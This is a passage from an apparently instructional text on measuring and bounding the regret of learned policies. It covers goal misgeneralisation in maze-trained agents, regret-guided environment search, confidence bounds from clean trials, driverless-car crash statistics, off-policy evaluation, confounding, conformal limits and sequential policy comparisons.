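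Ordinary training can overlook the error because it maximises average reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner falls short of the best possible average by at most 0.001, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best may produce this mouse. If the mouse is then used only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, its average shortfall could exceed 0.5, because it makes the error every time.

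A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.001 of the lowest possible can't fail in this way. In the basic theorem, the policy sees the whole maze, so some policy has no regret in any maze and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A regret within 0.001 of that is at most 0.001 in every maze, however often each type of maze occurs in use. When the policy sees only part of the maze, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

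To test whether real training achieves this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks and varied the share of revealing mazes (those where the two goals lead to different places) from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In the second task, the mouse could confuse the cheese with a dish. In the third, it collected keys to open chests, and a mouse trained with few keys and many chests could learn to collect keys for their own sake.

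The experiments compared training on random mazes with two regret-guided methods. The first, a form of prioritized level replay (PLR), keeps the random mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. The second, ACCEL, also makes small edits to those mazes. To estimate regret, each method used either the exact best reward possible in a maze, calculated by a separate program, or the highest reward the mouse had earned there so far.

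When trained on random mazes, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the mazes were revealing in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-guided methods learned the right goal when only 1% of the mazes were revealing. ACCEL with exact rewards was robust in all three tasks, even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing.

The results were worse when the best reward had to be estimated. In the key task, ACCEL with estimated rewards did worse than training on random mazes. The revealing mazes in that task have ten keys but only three chests, so the mouse rarely earns a high reward by chance. The method then underestimates the best possible reward and passes over the most useful mazes. The second row of the MaxMC example shows the same problem.

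The search also depends on which mazes it can produce. PLR can replay only mazes that random sampling has already produced, and in the main tests ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary maze into a revealing one. Both methods could therefore make revealing mazes more common in training only after random sampling had produced some. When edits could create revealing mazes, ACCEL could prevent the error even if the original training set had none.

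These methods need a correct reward in the unusual mazes too. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, the search would have found no regret when the mouse went there.

### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

A search can establish a lower bound on a policy's worst-case regret, but not an upper bound. If a second agent reliably outperforms the tested policy by 20 in some environment, the policy's worst-case regret is at least 20. If the second agent never does better, there may be no regret to find, the search may have missed the right environment, or the second agent may share the policy's weakness. Lee and colleagues likewise note that they could not tell whether a near collision was possible in the 82 two-aircraft encounters where their search found none.

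Running more searches doesn't guarantee that a system has no failures. A long series of random trials without a failure supports a confidence bound on the failure rate, but that calculation doesn't apply to a directed search, which doesn't sample at random. Some formal verification methods can prove that a model of a system has no failures by checking every possibility. Lee and colleagues note that these methods scale poorly to large systems, so engineers often have to simplify the model or check only part of it.

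The simulator may also miss some failures and make others too likely. In the aircraft tests, the sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay, so the search couldn't find near collisions caused by a faulty reading or a pilot who ignored the system. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that pilots get in real aircraft. Some of the failures it produced, in which a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft, are therefore even less likely in practice than in the simulator.

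Even when a failure is realistic, engineers can't calculate its regret without knowing what the system could have achieved. For mazes, a program can calculate the best route. But in one of the three-aircraft encounters, the middle aircraft had to avoid one aircraft below it and another descending from above, and Lee and colleagues couldn't say whether any instruction would have kept all three apart. If none would have, the system's regret was zero. If a better instruction did exist, this is the kind of failure engineers most need to fix, but they would have to find that instruction before they could tell.

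## What can finite data guarantee about a policy's regret?

Engineers often can't calculate the best result a system could have achieved, but they may be able to prove that it was no better than some figure. If they can also show that the policy's own value is no worse than another figure, the difference limits the suboptimality gap:

$$V^* - V(\pi) \;\le\; U - L$$

A policy's regret is V* − V(π), where V* is the value of the best policy and V(π) is the value of the policy under test. If U is an upper limit on V* and L is a lower limit on V(π), the regret is at most U − L. When both limits come from data, either can be wrong, but if each holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold with at least 95% confidence. Unlike regret bounds for systems that are still learning, this bound applies to a finished policy.

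Testing the policy provides only L. Suppose a warehouse robot picks up 60% of parcels. It might be the best robot possible, if the other 40% are too slippery for any gripper, or it might fall 40 percentage points short of a robot that could pick up every parcel. More trials would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't distinguish these cases.

### Where the upper limit comes from

The simplest upper limit on the best policy's average payoff is the highest payoff on the scale. This limit works well when a policy is nearly perfect. For example, a robot that picks up at least 99.9% of parcels can't be more than 0.1 percentage points below the best. On a hard task, even the best policy may fall far short of the maximum, so this limit can greatly overstate regret.

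A tighter limit comes from a clairvoyant relaxation, which imagines a chooser who can see the facts hidden from the system:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[u(\pi,s)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a u(a,s)\Big]$$

The chooser can always ignore the extra facts, so it does at least as well as any real policy. Suppose pedestrians are present on 10% of approaches to the crossing with the parked van, and the vehicle always slows.

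| Upper limit on the best value | U | Limit on the vehicle's gap |
|---|---|---|
| The highest payoff on the scale | 0 | 3 |
| A chooser who can see behind the van | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| The best policy that can't see behind the van | −3 | 0 |

The true gap is 0, since slowing is the best the vehicle can do without a better view. The clairvoyant limit is 2.7 because it counts the blocked view as a fault in the policy. The limit also depends on how often pedestrians are present, which engineers have to estimate. If they counted 100 pedestrians in 1,000 approaches, the rate could be as low as about 8.2%, so a safe value for U would be −0.25 instead of −0.3.

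Engineers can also use a strong reference policy, such as an experienced driver. U is then an upper limit on only that driver's value, so the result bounds regret relative to the driver. If the driver always proceeds past the van, a vehicle that does the same has no regret relative to the driver but still has a suboptimality gap of 7.

### Clean trials and the rule of three

Suppose a policy completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

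$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. After 100 trials without a failure, the limit is about 3%. A policy with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 100 without a failure. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3%, because that probability would also depend on what the engineers believed before the trials.

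If a failure has a loss of 1,000 and every other outcome has a loss of 0, a policy that fails with probability p has an expected loss of 1,000p. To show with 95% confidence that this loss is below 0.1, the policy must complete about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, because p must be below 1 in 10,000. No policy can have an expected loss below 0, so the same trials also show that the policy's suboptimality gap is below 0.1.

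A single failure in those 30,000 trials would raise the limit to 0.16. The engineers would then need about 47,400 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1. To pass reliably, a policy must also have a true expected loss well below 0.1. A policy with a true expected loss of 0.033 would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only 37% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Thirty thousand runs of one simulated crossing that differ only slightly in lighting may provide little more evidence than a single run. The policy must also stay the same. If a team gives 20 versions 30,000 trials each, and every version fails at exactly the limiting rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one has no failures. A team that released that version and reported only its trials would claim far more confidence than the evidence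 supports.

### Road deaths and driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. They used the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
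| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%. For a car that is 5% safer than human drivers, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock point out that these figures are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

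Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is close to RAND's 275 million. This doesn't show that the cars' death rate is at or below the human one, because the RAND figure applies only if nobody died and is based on a national rate that includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them.

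*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on their fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles, so this record alone can't rule out a rate several times that of human drivers.

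The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common and the difference is large. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had significantly lower rates than human drivers of crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

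Waymo's later figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since a fleet that averaged more than about nine such crashes over that distance would rarely have as few as three. A bigger concern is that the two counts may not measure the same thing. For example, Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report.

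Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, provide a check from outside the company. Human drivers don't report every minor bump to the police, so the researchers read the description of each automated-vehicle crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The result rests on 64 crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so the overall finding would reverse only if the researchers had missed about two crashes for every one they counted.

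The results ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to the 82% in Waymo's later figures. The study is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed for these rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage, so it can cover every company that files federal reports. But a company's cars could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers and still crash twice as often.

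The reference policy in all the mileage studies is the average driving in the area, including drunk and distracted driving. Relative to that policy, Waymo's cars have clearly negative regret on injury crashes. The company says it can't yet make the same comparison with NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

The data also give a rough upper limit on the suboptimality gap. Waymo's cars had about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a better policy could have avoided at most about that many. Some were probably unavoidable, because the count includes crashes caused entirely by other drivers. The rate is also an average over every software release so far, and the current version could be better or worse.

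### Estimating a policy from another policy's records

Driving hundreds of millions of miles with an untested policy is dangerous as well as slow. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records made while another policy was acting. The basic method is importance weighting, which the earlier highway tests used to correct for unusually dangerous traffic. Here it corrects for the actions of the system itself:

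$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{b(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}$$

G_i is the total payoff in log i, and H is the number of steps. The numerator is the probability that the new policy π takes the recorded action, and the denominator is the probability that the recorded policy b takes it. If a fleet slowed at a random fifth of crossings, each recorded slowdown has a weight of five when estimating the value of always slowing, and each crossing where the vehicle didn't slow has a weight of zero.

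The weights become extreme over several steps. Suppose the new policy requires one particular action at each of ten steps, and the recorded policy chose each required action half the time. About one log in 1,024 matches at all ten steps, and each matching log gets a weight of 1,024. Out of 10,000 logs, about ten match. If the new policy fails 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that none of these ten logs contains a failure. The 10,000 logs therefore provide about as much evidence as ten direct tests, and ten tests without a failure leave an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate.

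If 14 logs happen to match and all are successes, the formula gives an impossible success rate of 143%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n brings this back to 100% but introduces a small bias, and the estimate still relies on only 14 logs.

Importance weighting is much more practical for small changes to a policy. If the recorded policy chose each required action 95% of the time, about 60% of ten-step logs match the new policy, but only 0.6% of 100-step logs do. If the recorded policy never took a required action, the weight would involve dividing by zero, and no amount of data would help.

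### Combining the records with a model

A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction and uses the records to correct it. For a single decision, it is

$$\hat V_{DR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(x_i,\pi(x_i))+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{b(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(y_i-m(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

Here x is the recorded situation, y is the payoff, and m(x, a) is the model's prediction for action a. The term 𝟏{…} is 1 if the recorded action is the one the new policy would take and 0 otherwise.

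Suppose the fleet slowed on 200 of 1,000 approaches and engineers want to estimate the value of always slowing, which is really −3. If the model predicts −4, each recorded slowdown is 1 better than predicted. With a weight of 5, the 200 corrections add 1 to the average, which brings the estimate to −3. If the model correctly predicts −3 but the engineers think the fleet slowed only 10% of the time, the estimate is still right because the wrong weights have no prediction errors to multiply. With both mistakes, the corrections add 2 and the estimate is −2.

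The method therefore needs only one of its two ingredients to be right. When both are slightly wrong, the error in the estimate depends roughly on the product of their errors, so two 10% errors may produce an error of only about 1%. This lets engineers use flexible machine-learning models even though they improve slowly with more data. But the weights still multiply over a sequence of decisions, so poor overlap between the policies remains a problem.

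### How wide the margin has to be

Neither estimate is a guarantee until it has a margin. One standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to n independent values between 0 and B. With probability 1 − δ, the true mean is at least

$$\text{sample mean} - B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For direct trials with payoffs between 0 and 1, B is 1, and 150 trials are enough for a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence. In the ten-step example, a weighted payoff can be as high as 1,024, so the same margin requires about 157 million logs. Bounds that also use the variance of the weighted payoffs are much tighter but still require over 600,000 logs.

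Engineers can also get the upper limit U from records, but only for a specified class of policies. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines regret as the value of the best policy in the class minus the value of the policy used. To limit this regret, engineers need an upper bound on value that holds for every policy in the class at once, because any of them might be the best. Pessimistic methods for choosing a policy use lower bounds instead. If every policy in the class is bad, a policy can have zero regret and still be bad.

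### Facts that the records leave out

Off-policy evaluation can be badly wrong when the recorded decision-maker knew something that the records don't contain. Suppose human drivers at the crossing see feet under the van whenever a pedestrian is there, and slow down. If the log doesn't record the feet, an estimate from it gives the policy of always proceeding a value of 0, because no driver who proceeded hit anyone. The policy's true value at a 10% pedestrian rate is −10. Logging more approaches, however many, would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

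The glimpse of feet is an unobserved confounder, a hidden fact that affects both the action and the payoff. With such facts in play, the data alone can't determine a new policy's value. Jin, Xu and colleagues use a model that limits how strongly they could have influenced the recorded choice:

$$\frac{\text{odds}(a\mid x)}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\text{odds}(a\mid x,u)\;\le\;\Lambda\,\text{odds}(a\mid x)$$

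The odds of an action a are the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it. The outer terms use only the recorded facts x, while the middle term also uses the hidden facts u. The hidden facts have no influence on the odds when Λ is 1, and can at most double or halve them when Λ is 2.

Suppose drivers proceeded on half of the approaches and met a pedestrian on 2% of those. On the other half they slowed, which has a payoff of −3 whether or not a pedestrian is there, so the payoffs don't show whether one was. The pedestrian rate on those approaches could be up to Λ times as high.

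| Λ | Highest overall chance of a pedestrian | Lowest value of always proceeding | Better action in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −2 | Proceed |
| 2 | 3% | −3 | Equal |
| 3 | 4% | −4 | Slow |

The data are the same in every row, so the decision depends on how much the engineers think the drivers knew. Jin, Xu and colleagues suggest estimating Λ by leaving out each recorded fact in turn and measuring how much the odds change. This assumes the hidden facts matter about as much as the recorded ones, but a driver's glimpse of feet could matter far more than the weather or time of day.

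They applied the method to two US social programmes. In a study of job training, a standard method that ignores confounding recommended training nearly everyone. As they allowed for more confounding, their method narrowed the recommendation to people with more education but low previous earnings. For Head Start, a programme for young children, the standard method enrolled nobody, while theirs prioritised children from families with low incomes and less-educated mothers. These results show that confounding can change the recommendation, but they don't show which recommendation is right. The regret bounds are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as the sample grows very large, and they fail if the real confounding exceeds the chosen Λ.

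When the records come from a machine, engineers can log every input the old policy used and the probability of each action, so no unrecorded fact can have influenced the choice. But many deployed policies always take the same action in the same situation, so their records contain no evidence about the alternatives. Adding a little randomness solves this where the alternatives are harmless, but at a blocked crossing, randomly proceeding to gather data would put people at risk.

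### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use past errors to set a limit for the next case, without assuming any particular distribution. Suppose engineers calculate the hindsight regret of 99 episodes not used in training, and the 95th smallest regret is 12. If the next episode comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Its regret therefore has at least a 95% chance of being 12 or less.

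With n past episodes, the threshold for a guarantee of 1 − α is the regret in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The strongest guarantee that 99 episodes can support is 99%, using the largest regret among them. A guarantee of 99.99% needs at least 9,999 episodes.

The 95% is an average over both the possible sets of past episodes and new episodes. For one particular set of 99, the true share below the threshold could easily be 92% or 98%. The 95% is also an average over situations. If nine crossings in ten are quiet, the threshold could hold at all the quiet ones and only half of the busy ones, and the overall figure would still be 95%. If an operator then moved the fleet to a district of busy crossings, the threshold would hold only half the time.

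Separate thresholds for quiet and busy crossings would fix this example if engineers thought of the distinction and had enough episodes of each type. If they know how the frequency of each situation has changed, they can also reweight the old episodes. Other methods raise the threshold after each miss and lower it after successes. These can keep the long-run share of misses near 5% even under shift, but engineers must be able to observe the regret each time, and the misses may all occur just after conditions change.

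A planner can also cause the shift. If it uses conformal limits to drive more boldly, other drivers will react differently than drivers did in the past episodes, so the old threshold may no longer apply.

A valid conformal limit doesn't bound average regret. If 95% of episodes have a regret of at most 12 and the rest can reach 1,000, the average could be as high as about 61.

### Comparing two policies without fixing the number of trials

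Engineers often only want to know whether a new policy is better than the current one. In a conventional test, they fix the number of trials, run them all and then analyse the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) notes that Barnard's test, a powerful method for comparing two success rates from a fixed number of trials, gives no direct way to choose that number in advance. With too few trials, the test will probably miss a real improvement, and with too many, the robots keep running for days after the result is clear.

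Checking the results regularly and stopping once they look significant makes a false alarm more likely. If two policies are equally good and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten evenly spaced checks raise the overall chance to about 19%. Sequential tests, which *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* develops for robots, allow repeated checks without this increase.

A simple sequential test lets engineers check after every task whether a new policy is better than an old one. They run both policies on the same tasks and ignore any task where both succeed or both fail. They start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 1.5 whenever only the new policy succeeds and by 0.5 whenever only the old one does. If the new policy is no better, the expected score never rises above 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The engineers can therefore declare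 the new policy better as soon as the score reaches 20.

If the new policy wins every task on which the two policies get different results, eight such tasks are enough. If it wins 80% of them, the test needs about 17 on average. If it wins only 60%, the score tends to shrink, so the engineers need multipliers closer to 1, such as 1.2 and 0.8, and about 150 tasks. They must choose the multipliers before seeing the results.

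Scoring each trial as only a success or a failure can be too crude, since dropping a parcel and dropping it on someone's foot both count as one failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) addresses comparisons with more than two outcomes. Including rare, severe outcomes widens the payoff range, which usually means more trials are needed for the same certainty.

A win in such a test shows that the old policy has some regret relative to the new one on these tasks, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the new policy's regret, because both policies may perform far below the best achievable level.

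### Averages and worst cases

Most of these guarantees concern an average over the situations in the test. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the average loss is probably below 0.1, but the trials will very likely have missed a situation that occurs once in a million trials. If the policy always fails in that situation, at a loss of 1,000, those failures add 0.001 to the average. If the operator later moves the policy to a place where the situation occurs once in a hundred trials, they would add 10.

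Engineers can extend a bound on average loss from testing to new conditions if they know how much those conditions can differ from the test conditions. If no situation is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the expected loss in use is at most ten times the bound from testing. But if a situation arises in use that could not have occurred in testing, the ratio is infinite and this method gives no guarantee.

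The rule of three also gives a limit on how common high regret is. If the largest regret in 3,000 random trials is 20, engineers can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of situations have a regret above 20. They can't tell from the trials how high the regret in those situations gets. A directed search may find some of them, but it can't set an upper limit on their regret either.

Finite tests can put an upper limit on worst-case regret only with an assumption about the situations between the tests. Suppose a car's expected regret changes by at most 2 for each metre per second of speed, and is at most 1 in precise tests at every whole number of metres per second. Every speed in the tested range is within half a metre per second of a test, so expected regret can't exceed 2 in that range. Testing every combination of three conditions at ten levels each takes 1,000 tests, and with ten conditions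 it takes 10 billion.

The assumption can also be false. In Tempe, the software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time her label changed, so a slight difference in what the sensors detected could make the predicted path jump. Tests on either side of such a jump could show low regret without being reliable evidence about the situations between them.
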